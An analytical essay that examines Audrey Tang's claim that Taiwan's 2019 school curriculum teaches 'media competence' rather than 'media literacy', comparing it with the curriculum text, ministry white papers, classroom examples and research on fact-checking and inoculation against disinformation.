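# Audrey Tang's case for teaching media competence instead of media literacy in Taiwan's schools

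## What Tang means by media competence

Audrey Tang, a programmer and Taiwan's former digital minister, argues that schools should teach pupils to make and check media themselves, as journalists do, and not only to read other people's media critically. Tang calls the ability to make and check media "media competence", or sometimes "competency", and uses "media literacy" only for the ability to read and judge it. In Tang's account, Taiwan's schools moved from literacy to competence in 2019, when they began to use a new national curriculum, and the move helps protect the public against disinformation. Taiwan's government defines disinformation as false information that someone spreads deliberately and that causes public harm.

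### Tang's part in the curriculum

The 2019 curriculum, formally the 12-Year Basic Education Curriculum, runs from the first year of primary school to the end of senior high school. Schools, textbook publishers and the government use its guidelines as their main reference for courses, textbooks and examinations (Taipei Times, 2023). A successor is due in 2029. Taiwan's Ministry of Education lists hands-on experience, exploration and the common good among the curriculum's emphases. The general guidelines, which came first, in November 2014, name nine core competencies, including one that covers technology, information and media.

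Tang dropped out of junior high school, worked as a programmer and entrepreneur, and joined g0v, a community of volunteers who build software for civic use. In 2014 Tang joined protesters who occupied Taiwan's parliament to oppose a trade deal with China. At the end of that year Tang became a "reverse mentor", an adviser under 35 to a serving minister. Tang recounted this in *2019-11-25 German Journalists visit* (2019), a transcript on SayIt, a site where Tang's office published records of meetings and interviews. Tang entered the cabinet in October 2016 as a minister without portfolio, served as the first Minister of Digital Affairs from August 2022 to May 2024, and has been an ambassador-at-large since October 2024.

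Tang sat on the national curriculum committee before joining the cabinet. The committee was at the National Academy for Educational Research, the state body that develops the curriculum, and the World Economic Forum's biography *Audrey Tang* lists the seat among Tang's public posts. TIME wrote in 2017 that Tang had been "a driving force in designing the curriculum". An earlier, more modest account comes from 陳美潔 (Chen Meijie)'s notes on *開源協作 改造社會*, a lecture on open-source collaboration that Tang gave on 4 December 2015. According to the notes, the education ministry had revised the history guidelines in a process that outsiders could not follow. Unidentified people joined the drafting, and the recordings no longer existed by the time anyone asked for them. After high-school students objected, the curriculum committee decided to publish its membership and attendance lists, but some members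 resisted publishing the minutes because the committee lacked the staff to take good ones. Tang took this opportunity to join, and changed the rules so that the minutes were close to a verbatim record.

Chen's notes don't say when Tang joined the committee. The history dispute began in early 2014 and peaked in the summer of 2015, when students occupied the grounds of the education ministry. If Tang joined in the dispute's first months, there was still time to influence the general guidelines and their nine competencies. These were settled by the time of the 2015 protests, so if Tang joined then, Tang can only have worked on what followed, such as the guidelines for single subjects. It is safe to say that Tang sat on the committee and opened up its proceedings. Tang may also have shaped the item on media, but this is unproven. In SayIt's *2018-05-15 Interview with Morley J Weston* (2018),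 Tang says, "I was part of the committee, but no longer", and refers the interviewer to the academy for details.

### Readers and journalists

Tang has distinguished media literacy from media competence in several ways, which are not quite equivalent. The most common contrast is between consuming and producing. "Literacy is when you are consumer. Competence is when you produce", Tang said in an undated interview, citing a primary-school pupil who measures air quality with a small circuit board and middle-school pupils who fact-check presidential candidates during a debate. In *Conversation with Ezra Klein*, an interview from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs that seems to date from late 2022, Tang told the American journalist, "Literacy is when you read, and competence is when you also write." Elsewhere Tang has defined literacy as "how to appreciate journalism" and competence as "how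 to practice journalism".

Tang distinguishes media competence from literacy most sharply in the same ministry's *Interview with Yedioth Ahronoth*, probably from 2023. The interviewer for the Israeli newspaper said that readers should think for themselves and not believe everything. Tang answered that this was literacy, or critical thinking, and that a person who does it is "still a consumer".

The reasoning behind all of these starts from who can publish. In radio and television a few people speak and everyone else listens, and the most a listener can do is understand how the speaker has framed the story. A listener who sees that a report lacks context has no way to supply it to the other listeners, Tang told Klein. The internet removes that barrier. Taiwan treats broadband as a human right and guarantees ten megabits per second even on top of Yu Shan, its highest mountain, so that "everybody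 is a media by themselves", as Tang told the German journalists. People publish whether or not anyone has trained them, so Tang thinks schools should teach everyone the basics of journalism. Both of Tang's parents were journalists, which may be relevant.

This is a good argument for teaching pupils to publish responsibly, but it gives no reason to think they need critical reading any less. Tang does not usually suggest that they do, and has called literacy "just the first step".

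Tang has listed a competent pupil's skills as source checking, fact-checking, balancing viewpoints and building narratives, the tools people use to become "citizen media for their friends and family". In the Yedioth Ahronoth interview, Tang adds looking for bias and finding two unconnected sources before saying that something happened. Tang has also wanted examinations changed to test how pupils produce information "that is serving the common good", a moral condition that the shorter slogans leave out.

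Most of the list applies to readers as well as producers, since a careful reader also checks the source and looks for a second one. Only building a narrative and presenting it to other people clearly requires the pupil to make something.

### From "literacy" to "competence"

Tang described the idea before calling it "media competence". In 2017 Tang told TIME that the coming curriculum would include "media literacy", and explained this as "basic journalism training". In an early, undated remark, Tang named nearly everything on the later list (checking sources, checking facts, balancing diverse opinions), but said: "In our curriculum, we call it information technology and media literacy." In the Weston interview of May 2018, when the curriculum existed only in pilot classes, Tang still said "media literacy" throughout.

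In TRT World's *From competition to competency*, Tang contrasted core competency with core competitiveness, not with literacy. In Tang's account, the old system, with its standard answers, encouraged pupils to compete, and the new one should rely on their own motivation. The report is undated but seems to be from 2018, since it has the curriculum starting "from next year". "Media competency" comes up as one example of what schools might teach. The report adds that this means more than dealing with the media "as a passive consumer", but that is the reporter's paraphrase.

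The earliest firmly dated example of Tang's own contrast with literacy is from 25 November 2019, three months into the first school year of the new curriculum. Tang told the German journalists that "we don't just say media literacy", because the phrase puts a person in the position of reader or viewer, whereas "everybody is potentially a journalist". But in a remark from about the same month, Tang still used "media literacy" to explain the philosophy of the new curriculum.

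From 2020 Tang made the claim more strongly, dropping the "just" from the earlier wording. Schools teach "not media literacy", Tang said that year, but media competence, so that people can join fact-checking communities. In another 2020 remark, Tang said that the curriculum "officially dropped the word 'literacy'" for media, digital technology and data, and the Yedioth Ahronoth interview contains the same claim. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier remark in which Tang gave "media literacy" as the curriculum's own term. Some of the confusion comes from translation. The Mandarin word in the curriculum, *suyang* (素養), can be translated as either "literacy" or "competency", and a 2020 English-language column in the Taipei Times about the new guidelines switches between "literacy" and "competence" within a few lines.

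Tang was still drawing the contrast five years later. In archive.tw's *2025-12-08 Interview with Nikkei* (2025), Tang tells the Japanese business newspaper that literacy is "reading, understanding, and written examination", while competence is the power to "co-create". This merges the two older contrasts, since Tang had previously mentioned written examinations when criticizing competition, not when criticizing the treatment of people as passive readers. Tang also applies the distinction to adults, and advises newspapers to treat their readers as co-producers.

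Tang's most recent remarks, which probably date from 2026 because they follow the Nikkei interview in Tang's archive, add cooperation to the definition. Competency is now "producing information together", and Tang says that pupils gain from checking facts "as a peer group". Tang also returns to the softer wording that pupils learn "not just media literacy" but media competency.

Tang has never presented schooling as enough by itself. In 2017 it was one part of what TIME reported as a "cocktail" of solutions. Tang is blunter in Graham's *Audrey Tang Wants You to Sleep More, Steer the Machine*, an edited podcast transcript that seems to be from 2026. Tang says there that people in Silicon Valley in the early 2000s "naively" saw the trouble with online media as a problem of media literacy or data literacy, which people would fix by educating themselves. Tang says they were wrong because it is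 far easier to capture the brain's reward system with junk than to produce good information, and because willpower runs low towards bedtime. Tang does not mention competence at this point, and proposes greyscale screens and laws that change what platforms can profit from. The objection seems to apply to competence as well, since a pupil who has learned to check sources is not obviously better at putting the phone down.

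### How others define media literacy

The standard definitions of media literacy are broader than Tang's sense of "literacy". In December 1992 the Aspen Institute, an American policy organisation, brought together educators and advocates to define media literacy. Patricia Aufderheide's report of the meeting gives their definition as the ability of a citizen to "access, analyze, and produce information for specific outcomes". UNESCO's 2013 *Global Media and Information Literacy Assessment Framework* defines media and information literacy as a set of competencies for finding, understanding, evaluating, using, creating and sharing information and media content. The preamble to the European Union's 2018 revision of its audiovisual media directive ties media literacy to being able to access information and to use, critically assess and create media content.

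All three include making media, and all three predate the first school year of the 2019 curriculum. In UNESCO's version, literacy consists of competencies, so competence is not an alternative to it. Researchers in Taiwan have used the words the same way. *Enhancing Competency Indicators of Media Literacy in the Digital Era* (2024), a study from Taipei, measures how important educators and students find various competencies, and treats these as parts of media literacy.

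In a remark from before November 2019, Tang explained that "competency" won out mainly because people who talk about media literacy usually have in mind "the literacy as consumers of information". This is a claim about how people use the word, so a definition in a UNESCO document does not refute it. TIME's description of the planned lessons in 2017 gives the claim some support, since the skills it picked out were deciphering propaganda and sources of information, which are a reader's skills. But in the same interview Tang used "media literacy" to mean journalism training, so at least one speaker has used the term for production. Tang gives an impression, not a count, of whether media literacy classes neglect making things. Tang's explanation justifies choosing a different word for emphasis, but it doesn't justify telling foreign audiences that literacy simply is consumption.

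Tang's idea seems distinctive for its emphasis on journalism. A pupil who films a good advertisement has produced information for a specific outcome, which meets the Aspen definition of media literacy. But Tang would want to know what the pupil had checked, whose side of the story was missing and whom the advertisement served.

### Three pupils

Tang says that sharing information "is an act of producing media", which is why the curriculum calls the relevant ability competence instead of literacy. If so, a pupil who forwards a message about a food scare to the family chat group is producing media, and almost everyone with a phone is a producer as well as a consumer. This fits Tang's point that everybody now publishes. But forwarding a message takes no skill, so "competence" must mean producing media well.

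A pupil who makes a meme without checking its claim, and sees it spread around the school, fits both of Tang's best-known descriptions of media competence, because the pupil writes as well as reads and produces as well as consumes. But the pupil doesn't fit Tang's longer descriptions. Tang has said that competence means doing "the journalistic work" of checking sources and balancing them against each other. The pupil has done neither, so the meme may be spreading a false rumour. Tang doesn't object to memes as such. In the Nikkei interview, Tang praises one that was made to calm a rush on toilet paper, after a false rumour that mask production was using up the supply of tissue pulp. It showed Su Tseng-chang, then Taiwan's premier, wiggling his bottom over the caption "We only have one pair of buttocks".

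The hardest case for Tang is a pupil who sees a doubtful claim, traces it to its source, finds a second source that contradicts it, and publishes nothing. By the consumer-and-producer test this is only literacy, and in the Yedioth Ahronoth wording the pupil is "still a consumer". Yet Tang also says that people are protected by "the act of going through the fact-checking process oneself" rather than by the finished fact-check, and compares the effect to inoculation. This pupil has gone through that process, and so has gained the protection that competence is meant to provide, unlike the popular meme-maker.

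Tang could answer that the habit won't last without an audience. Tang has said that people master a technique only "by contributing to the commons", which would make publishing part of the training as well as its result. Tang's recent remarks about checking facts as a peer group suggest an easier answer. A pupil who discusses the finding with classmates has already told somebody and need not publish it.

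## What the 2019 curriculum says and what schools teach

Tang's claim that the 2019 curriculum "officially dropped the word 'literacy'" doesn't match the official English translation. The Ministry of Education's *Curriculum Guidelines of 12-Year Basic Education* (2014) titles its media competency "Information and Technology Literacy and Media Literacy", almost exactly what Tang called it in an earlier remark. The Mandarin original supports the later claim slightly better. But it contains very little about making media, which matters more to Tang's argument than the competency's name.

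### Item B2

The ministry sorted the nine core competencies into three dimensions. Autonomous action covers wellness and self-improvement, problem solving, and planning and innovation. Communication and interaction covers symbols and expression; technology, information and media; and the arts. Social participation covers morality and citizenship, teamwork, and cultural and global understanding. The competency that includes media is coded B2 because it is the second item in the second dimension.

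B2's Mandarin title is 科技資訊與媒體素養, "technology, information and media *suyang*" ("literacy" or "competency"). Under its description, pupils should be able to make good use of technology, information and all kinds of media (具備善用科技、資訊與各類媒體之能力). They should also develop *suyang* in the related ethics and in media *shidu*, a narrower word for reading and discerning (培養相關倫理及媒體識讀的素養). They should then be able to analyse, think through and criticise people's relationship with technology, information and media (俾能分析、思辨、批判人與科技、資訊及媒體之關係). The ministry's English version translates 思辨 as "speculate about", but the word means careful reasoning.

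The ministry also wrote a version of B2 for each stage of schooling:

| Stage | Using | Understanding or criticising |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | Use technology and information at a basic level | Understand the meaning and influence of media content |
| Junior high | Make good use of technology, information and media to learn better | Notice and think through how people interact with technology, information and media |
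| Upper secondary | Use technology, information and media appropriately | Read and criticise all kinds of media, and reflect on ethical questions |

None of these verbs is about producing media. "Make good use of" could include filming a report, but it could equally mean watching a recorded lesson. Primary pupils only have to understand media, not use it. The drafters did ask pupils to make things in other items. Under B3, the next item, pupils should learn to "appreciate, create, and share arts", and under B1 primary pupils learn writing and composition.

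Tang could reply that the curriculum goes beyond B2. Pupils also learn to express themselves under B1 and to take part in public affairs under C1, so a pupil who checks a rumour and reports on it to the class is practising all three. A good teacher could use the curriculum this way. But a teacher whose pupils use media for study, read it critically and discuss its ethics has met B2 in full, even if none of them publishes anything.

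### Two words for "literacy"

The ministry's translation renders the two Mandarin words inconsistently. *Suyang* is "Literacy" in B2's title but "competencies" in the description below it, where "literacy" translates *shidu* instead. In the upper-secondary version, *shidu* becomes "interpret". An English reader who sees "literacy" can't tell which Mandarin word the drafters wrote.

If Tang meant that the title refers to *suyang* and not merely *shidu*, the remark is fair, because *suyang* in the curriculum includes knowledge, ability and attitude, while *shidu* is roughly what Tang means by "literacy". But the drafters also kept *shidu* in B2's description and in the upper-secondary version. The junior high version of B2 for technology, the subject that includes computing, uses the word too. The course plan of a Taipei school, 臺北市興雅國民中學's *114學年度部定課程計畫* (2025), quotes this version, under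 which pupils should have "the ability of media *shidu*" (媒體識讀的能力). Some of the drafters evidently thought "literacy" was a good translation of *suyang*. In an August 2015 draft of the technology guidelines, written for public hearings, the English words "Technological Literacy" follow the Mandarin for technological *suyang*.

Tang doesn't seem to need the distinction in Mandarin. In July 2022, Tang appeared on 新聞真假掰, a National Education Radio programme about disinformation. In the Taiwan FactCheck Center's transcript, Tang uses 媒體素養, the ordinary term for media literacy, to mean the habit of checking a message instead of passing it on. When the host asked which kinds of media *suyang* mattered most, Tang named fact-checking, which Tang said many people should do and not just one centre, and later added balance. Tang calls these skills competence in English. When the host asked about digital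 *suyang*, Tang answered with the new curriculum's motto of initiative, interaction and the common good.

### What the new curriculum replaced

Tang said the dropped word was in the curriculum of "10 years ago". Tang was speaking in 2020, so this probably meant the nine-year curriculum that primary and junior high schools followed before 2019. The National Academy for Educational Research's *核心素養發展手冊* (2015), a handbook for the people who drafted the new subject guidelines, gives the general aims of that curriculum as "ten basic abilities" (十大基本能力). It argues that *suyang* suits present-day Taiwan better than 能力, "ability". So the drafters replaced a word for "ability" with one often translated as "literacy", which is nearly the opposite of the change Tang described.

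The academy also listed technology, information and media *suyang* among the important matters that the ten abilities had left out. By the academy's account, the new curriculum added media literacy to the general aims. Tang may have been thinking of the guidelines for a single subject, where the old wording could have been different, but didn't name one in the remark.

The most charitable reading of Tang's argument sets the label aside. The curriculum development guide of February 2014 (十二年國民基本教育課程發展指引) sets out the theory behind the nine items. It uses *suyang* to translate the "key competencies" of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the similar list that the European Commission drew up for lifelong learning. "Competency" is therefore a good translation, and the ministry uses it for the nine items as a group. The guide calls for teachers to stop transmitting subject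 knowledge and help pupils learn through questions, discussion, performance and hands-on work, with teaching materials that give them chances to observe, explore, discuss and create. If Tang means that the curriculum moved from knowledge for its own sake towards what pupils can do with it, Tang is right. This reading also fits the contrast with written examinations that Tang drew for the Nikkei in 2025.

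This change to competency-based teaching applied to every subject, though, and a competency-based media lesson can consist entirely of critical reading, as long as pupils practise on messages they might really receive. For example, under B2 in the guide's sample wording for civics, pupils at general senior high schools think about media messages, choose among them and judge whether they are correct.

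### The white papers

The ministry's separate policy on media literacy gives making media a clearer place. The ministry published its first media literacy white paper in October 2002 and later called it a pioneering step in Asia. Its successor, *數位時代媒體素養教育白皮書* (2023), says the first paper aimed to give people media literacy knowledge and skills and to build a healthier media society. Mass media dominated in 2002, and Facebook, YouTube and Instagram did not yet exist.

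Liu Hui-wen (劉慧雯), a journalism professor who co-wrote the 2023 paper, compared the older approach to opening a black box. In a radio interview that the Taiwan FactCheck Center summarised, she said that few people worked in the media then, so the important thing was to understand the media. Now that everyone with a phone is a small media outlet, she said, people need to understand what they themselves are doing.

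In the 2023 white paper, the ministry defined media literacy by five abilities, which it adapted from a European framework:

- Access is finding, using and managing media and information.
- Analysis is judging their quality, viewpoint and credibility, and their possible effects.
- Creation is making content that has substance and meets a need, and expressing one's purpose with confidence.
- Reflection is applying ethics and social responsibility to one's own communication.
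- Action is using media to take part in society and exercise civic rights.

Critical thinking is central to all five. The ministry also changed how it describes citizens, from an audience that only receives information to "creator-users" (創用者) who both receive and send it.

This is very close to Tang's argument about who can publish, but the ministry called it media literacy and kept reading as a large part of it. The ministry's list of what people should learn has seven areas of ability, with two each for access and analysis and one each for creation, reflection and action. In the preface, the education minister wrote that B2 itself teaches people to understand the creative potential of media tools, which is a generous reading because B2's text has no verb for creating.

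The ministry added creation to its plans for schools gradually. One of the three aims in its 2022 annual plan was the ability to create and share. In March 2025 a teaching reference guide for schools (媒體素養教育教學參考指引), based on the white paper, set out ten tasks for each stage, two of them under creation. Primary pupils verify sources and make content with words, pictures and video. Junior high pupils check facts, follow copyright rules in what they produce, and plan or join civic action. Upper secondary pupils use digital tools to tell true information from false and use the influence of media in public affairs.

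Tang's description of the 2019 curriculum fits this guide much better than it fits B2. But the guide is only a reference for teachers, and it uses the English word "media-literate" for the citizens it is meant to help produce. Production was already part of Taiwanese media education before 2019. The public broadcaster had opened PeoPo, a website for citizen reporters, in 2007, and ran film-making classes around the country.

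### In the classroom

Media literacy has no subject of its own, so teachers of other subjects have to work it in, and they may cover little of it. In the academy's handbook, the worked example for mathematics turns B2 into knowing what a calculator can and cannot do. The academy also told drafters that a subject need not cover all nine competencies.

Schools began adopting the curriculum in 2019 with the first year of primary, junior high and senior high school, then added the next year group at each level every year, under a timetable described by the National Academy for Educational Research (2019). When Tang told audiences in 2020 that Taiwanese schools taught competence, at most half of the twelve year groups had started on the new curriculum. On this timetable, the last primary year group changed over in 2024, and the first pupils to spend all twelve years under the new curriculum will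 finish in 2031.

A keen teacher's lesson plan from New Taipei covers seven 40-minute lessons for a sixth-grade class of 25 in the 2022–23 school year, when sixth-grade textbooks still followed the old curriculum. The teacher says a cup of tea is sweet, and pupils stand on one side of the room or the other depending on whether they believe it. Two classmates then drink tea, and the pupils choose which of them to trust. The teacher reported that the class believed the more popular child, which led to a discussion of experts, idols and following the crowd.

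The pupils then practise fact-checking. They run a reverse image search on a photograph of dumped bananas from a 2018 Facebook post and find that the photograph dates from 2007. They investigate a video in which a car explodes after someone disinfects the key with alcohol, and compare the fact-checking sites they used. Finally, each pupil picks a news item, records the sites, search terms and techniques used to check it, and presents the result. The other pupils have to ask, in English, "How did you prove?"

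This is close to what Tang wants. Pupils do the checking themselves, partly in groups, and share what they find, though only with classmates. The plan's standard is a little lower than Tang's in one place. Its model answer about the exploding car relies on a single web article, while Tang asks for two unconnected sources.

Liu described a project that goes further, in which primary pupils work as reporters. They start with a questionnaire and find problems around them, such as school uniforms that feel damp and sticky. They then interview people, investigate, and produce a series of reports aimed at solving the problem. This is media competence in Tang's full sense, including its concern for the common good. But Liu and the New Taipei teacher were both presenting work they thought worth copying, so we can't tell from these examples what an ordinary pupil gets.

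### Teachers, examinations and hours

Liu also said that most teachers have no background in media and don't know where to begin. The ministry listed several ways it has tried to help in the 2023 white paper. It subsidises "base schools", where teachers form study groups, develop course modules and support other schools in the area. Universities that train teachers must include media literacy in their course planning, along with other major topics. Serving teachers can take online courses or attend workshops in which they practise teaching. A proposal for media production courses is particularly relevant to Tang's argument, because it would give teachers some experience of making media before they teach it. But the ministry only undertook to "encourage" universities, media companies and civic groups to offer these courses.

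Teaching pupils to publish also conflicts somewhat with protecting them from what others publish. In the same paper the ministry named disinformation, short videos and the security of personal data as the main problems, and much of its programme for schools consists of warnings about them. The tablets it provides for pupils block apps and social networks unrelated to teaching. This is sensible for twelve-year-olds, but it means that pupils will do much of their real publishing where their teachers cannot see it.

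The most charitable reading of Tang depends on competency-based teaching, which has had its own difficulties. In 2021 the Humanistic Education Foundation, a Taiwanese campaign group, complained that many public schools only paid lip service to it. Its examples, as reported in the Taipei Times, came from exams. A primary school in Taoyuan had pupils read a passage about COVID-19 in a mathematics exam, then gave them unrelated tasks such as rounding numbers. A high school in Kaohsiung set questions on the 1935 Taiwan Exposition that only required students to remember dates and facts. The foundation wasn't discussing media lessons, but if teachers could treat competency as a longer introduction to the same kind of question, they could do the same in a lesson on fake news.

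Limited teaching time is probably a bigger obstacle. The ministry's technology guidelines set no hours for primary schools and only suggest that they use their flexible periods, according to a 2018 Taipei city teaching outline. Taipei already gave pupils in years three to six a weekly computing lesson and wrote the outline to preserve this advantage. Elsewhere, teaching time depends on what each school or local government decides.

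At junior high school, computing typically gets one lesson a week. *114學年度領域學習課程計畫*, a 2025–26 course plan from 南投縣日新國民中學 in Nantou, allots 21 lessons to a term of eighth-grade computing. Getting to know media *shidu* is one of five aims, alongside information ethics, modular programming, arrays and a project in Scratch, a programming language for beginners. An eighth-grade plan from Changhua gives media *shidu* a single lesson. These are individual schools' plans, and pupils may meet the topic again in civics or Mandarin. None of the thirty actions in the white paper sets a minimum number of lessons, although the ministry promised regular surveys of how media-literate pupils are and how well the teaching works. One lesson is enough to show a class how a reverse image search works, but the uniform reporters would not have finished writing their questionnaire in that time.

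## Whether checking and making media protects people from disinformation

Tang's comparison of fact-checking with inoculation belongs to a longer argument about schools and censorship, which has four premises:

1. Reading finished fact-checks does little to protect people.
2. Going through the checking process does protect them, especially in a group.
3. Schools can give every pupil this experience.
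4. A public with this training needs the state to remove less content.

Tang isn't consistent about what the training protects people from, sometimes naming disinformation and sometimes, as in one recent remark, "polarization and conspiracy theories". Tang has also said that top-down fact-checking doesn't protect people against "a high PPM", but that pupils who check facts together can overcome it. PPM, or "polarization per minute", is Tang's name for how much divisive material people meet as they scroll. Tang says recommendation systems raise PPM because angry users stay longer. Tang gives no way to measure PPM, so it is best read as a figure of speech.

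Most of the relevant experiments measure whether people believe false claims, but a person could become very good at spotting false headlines and still dislike the other party as much as before.

### The comparison with vaccines

The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s. Just as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened virus, McGuire exposed people to a weak attack on something they believed, along with a refutation, so that they could resist a stronger attack later. Inoculation is "passive" if people read the refutation and "active" if they produce it themselves. Tang's claim is roughly that only active inoculation works.

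In CPJ's *Q&A*, a 2019 interview with the Committee to Protect Journalists, Tang used the vaccine comparison differently, to describe a government message. Each ministry had a team that tried to publish a convincing counter-story within 60 minutes of detecting a disinformation campaign, so that most people would see the counter-story first, without having checked anything themselves. In a 2022 radio interview, Tang compared laughing at a joke that debunks a rumour to a fourth or fifth vaccine dose, but also said that people gain immunity when they decide to check something themselves. These accounts could all be true, but if a ministry's message can inoculate people, they don't need to do the checking themselves to gain protection.

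Tang prefers "prebunking", which comes before people meet a rumour, to debunking, which comes after. A pupil who checks a rumour in class has already met it, so the exercise debunks that rumour and can at best prebunk later ones, presumably those that use similar tricks.

Tang told Yedioth Ahronoth, according to the transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, that "we found" the process of checking claims protects people and the resulting reports don't. Tang cited no study in the interview, and nobody appears to have published one that compares Taiwanese people who check claims with people who read the results. Elsewhere, Tang has said only that people who check facts "might become inoculated", which is easier to defend.

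### Pupils and presidential candidates

In Tang's main example, junior high pupils check the statements of three presidential candidates during a debate, and a live broadcast carries their corrections. In the radio interview, though, the people looking for errors in the transcript only "included some junior high students", and their findings fed into a live stream like a sports commentator's remarks. Tang has also told the story with high school students, whose names could appear on national television. Tang once said that students' checking of candidates "actually happened during this election", but in another remark said that organisers can recruit "thousands of, I'm sure, middle schoolers", and that Tang would have joined at 15. This second remark sounds more like a guess about who would want to take part than a count of who did.

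The example seems to come from the January 2020 election. *Collaborating for Democracy*, a column by Tang on the website of Tang's government office, PDIS, traces the project to a g0v hackathon in May 2019. H.C. Chien, who founded the team behind the news site READr, proposed that news organisations pool their work. Volunteers would transcribe videos of the candidates' speeches, and the project would sort the transcripts and send them to news organisations, which would verify the content. At the time of the column, 14 media outlets and other partners and nearly 1,000 volunteers had joined. Tang has elsewhere spoken of "thousands" of volunteers, 11 media partners and three fact-checking institutions.

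In an independent account, *一起來Fact Check!即時事實查核挺進2020總統選舉*, the communication professor 胡元輝 (Hu Yuan-hui) describes a sudden boom in live fact-checking at the 2020 election's only presidential debate, on 29 December 2019. Six organisations from READr's project checked 45 statements between them. A separate team from the Taiwan FactCheck Center, a professional organisation, checked 20 statements with five staff and four outside checkers. The closest match to Tang's live broadcast was at an earlier event where the candidates presented their policies. The news site Watchout checked their claims live online, in partnership with the television broadcaster CTS.

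Neither Hu nor Tang's column mentions school pupils. Some may well have taken part, since volunteers could help with the transcripts online, but nobody seems to have published how many did. Much of the work open to them was transcription, which is useful but isn't what Tang says protects people.

The new curriculum also can't have contributed much to them, since only first-year junior high pupils had started on it, four months before the debate. By the next presidential election, in January 2024, all of junior high had switched to it. For the debate before that election, Taiwan FactCheck Center's *2024總統候選人電視辯論會查核總說明* lists a team of mainly the center's own editors and reporters.

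### How volunteers check a rumour

Cofacts, where Tang suggests pupils report the mistakes they find, is better documented. Programmers from g0v started it in 2017 to deal with rumours on LINE, Taiwan's dominant messaging app, where outsiders cannot see what people send each other. A check works as follows:

1. Someone receives a doubtful message and forwards it to the Cofacts chatbot.
2. The chatbot searches a database of earlier messages and, if it finds a match, sends back the existing replies.
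3. If there is no match, the user can submit the message to the database, which anyone can read.
4. A volunteer investigates and writes a reply, labelling the message as containing misinformation, containing correct information, opinion, or impossible to fact-check.
5. Other users can add competing replies or vote the existing ones up or down.
6. The chatbot passes the replies to the person who asked and to anyone who forwards the same message later.

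Zhao and Naaman (2023), in *Unraveling the Potential of Crowds*, compared Cofacts with two professional services, MyGoPen and the Taiwan FactCheck Center. They matched requests on Cofacts with professional articles about the same rumour. Cofacts answered first in 754 of the 879 cases where no professional had published a check before the request. Cofacts and the professionals agreed 98.8% of the time when both gave a clear verdict of true or false.

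The speed advantage is convincing. The accuracy figure is less impressive, because nearly all the rumours were false. After excluding cases that volunteers could have copied from professionals, Zhao and Naaman had 321 verdicts to compare, and the professionals had rated 309 of these messages false. A volunteer who called everything false would have agreed with the professionals 96% of the time. Still, the volunteers wrongly accepted at most four false messages and rejected no true ones, so they were clearly careful.

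The volunteers also relied on professional fact-checkers. A professional article already existed for roughly half of the requests the volunteers answered. Seven graduate students who rated 40 pairs of original fact-checks, without knowing who wrote them, found the professional ones slightly more objective and persuasive and the volunteers' slightly clearer.

The number of volunteers is the more important finding for Tang's argument. By July 2021, only 1,823 people had ever answered a request. One account had written about 48% of the replies, and eight others had written nearly a third. Code for All's *Democratizing Fact-Checking with Cofacts* (2023) reports that in one month of 2023, more than 57,000 people used the chatbot and over 500,000 found the website. Nearly everyone who benefits from Cofacts is therefore reading finished fact-checks. If these did little good, Cofacts would be protecting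 a few hundred regular volunteers and hardly anyone else.

### Whether finished fact-checks work

Cofacts publishes fact-checks, and these do some good. *Two Fault Lines* (2026), a paper on crowdsourced notes on X posts, cites a meta-analysis of 30 studies by Walter and colleagues (2020), in which fact-checks moved political beliefs by 0.29 standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. In *The Global Effectiveness of Fact-Checking* (2021), Porter and Wood ran experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. They found that fact-checks reduced false beliefs and that most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

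Tang says that polarized messages take root in the mind and that debunking "sometimes just reinforces" them. Psychologists took this "backfire effect" seriously in the 2010s, but it has proved hard to reproduce. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Wood and Porter tested more than 10,000 participants on 52 political issues and didn't find it.

Tang would have a stronger argument in the fact that professionals can't check everything. *Two Fault Lines* describes an experiment by Pennycook and colleagues (2020) in which putting warnings on some false headlines made the unmarked false headlines seem more accurate. Readers who can check claims themselves depend less on a professional having already done so. This is a good reason to teach checking, even if finished fact-checks are useful too.

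### Whether doing it yourself works better

McGuire's own early results are evidence against Tang's argument. In experiments that McGuire and Papageorgis published in 1961, students defended beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as the value of brushing one's teeth. Reading a prepared refutation made them more resistant to a later attack on those beliefs than writing their own refutation did.

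Active methods have done better in newer experiments, though the activity is usually a game. In *Towards Psychological Herd Immunity* (2021), Basol and colleagues randomly assigned 1,777 people to play Go Viral!, read UNESCO infographics about COVID-19 misinformation, or play Tetris. Go Viral! players learn manipulation techniques by spreading misleading posts on an imaginary social network. Both the game and the infographics helped people recognise manipulation, but the game helped somewhat more. This favours active learning somewhat, although the players were making misinformation rather than checking it.

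The advantage may not last. *Psychological Booster Shots Targeting Memory Increase Long-Term Resistance against Misinformation* (Maertens et al., 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 participants. Inoculation by text or video could remain effective for a month, while the effect of games seemed to fade sooner. Reminders of the lesson helped, so a school that returns to the subject every term might do better than one that teaches it once.

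There is also some doubt about what the games teach. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed earlier studies of Go Viral! and a similar game, Bad News, and found that players became more inclined to call any item false but no better at telling true news from false. A media lesson with the same effect would not teach pupils what Tang wants them to learn.

The experiments closest to Tang's claim ask people to investigate a story themselves. *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase Its Perceived Veracity* (Aslett et al., 2024) reports five such studies. People who searched online to evaluate a false article became more likely to believe it, by about 19% in the first study. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sources. The participants had no training, so the studies don't test media competence, and Tang could reasonably say that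 they show why schools should teach people to check properly. But they are fairly strong evidence that checking doesn't protect people unless they do it well.

### Whether schools can teach it

Skill in checking seems teachable. Wineburg and colleagues (2022) tested six 50-minute lessons on "lateral reading" with 499 American high school students. Lateral reading is the professional fact-checker's habit of leaving an unfamiliar website to see what others say about it. Students who took the lessons improved more than those in ordinary classes.

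Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues report a much larger trial in *Countering Misinformation Early* (2025). They worked with a state agency in Bihar, one of India's poorest states, to offer a four-month course on health misinformation, in an experiment that covered 583 villages and about 13,500 students. Those who took the course became better at telling true information from false. They were still better at it four months after the course ended, and the improvement extended to political claims, which the course hadn't covered. Their parents improved as well. This is the best evidence for Tang's hope that schools can protect the public, including people who have left school. But the course was for what the paper calls "consumers of information", the role that Tang wants pupils to outgrow.

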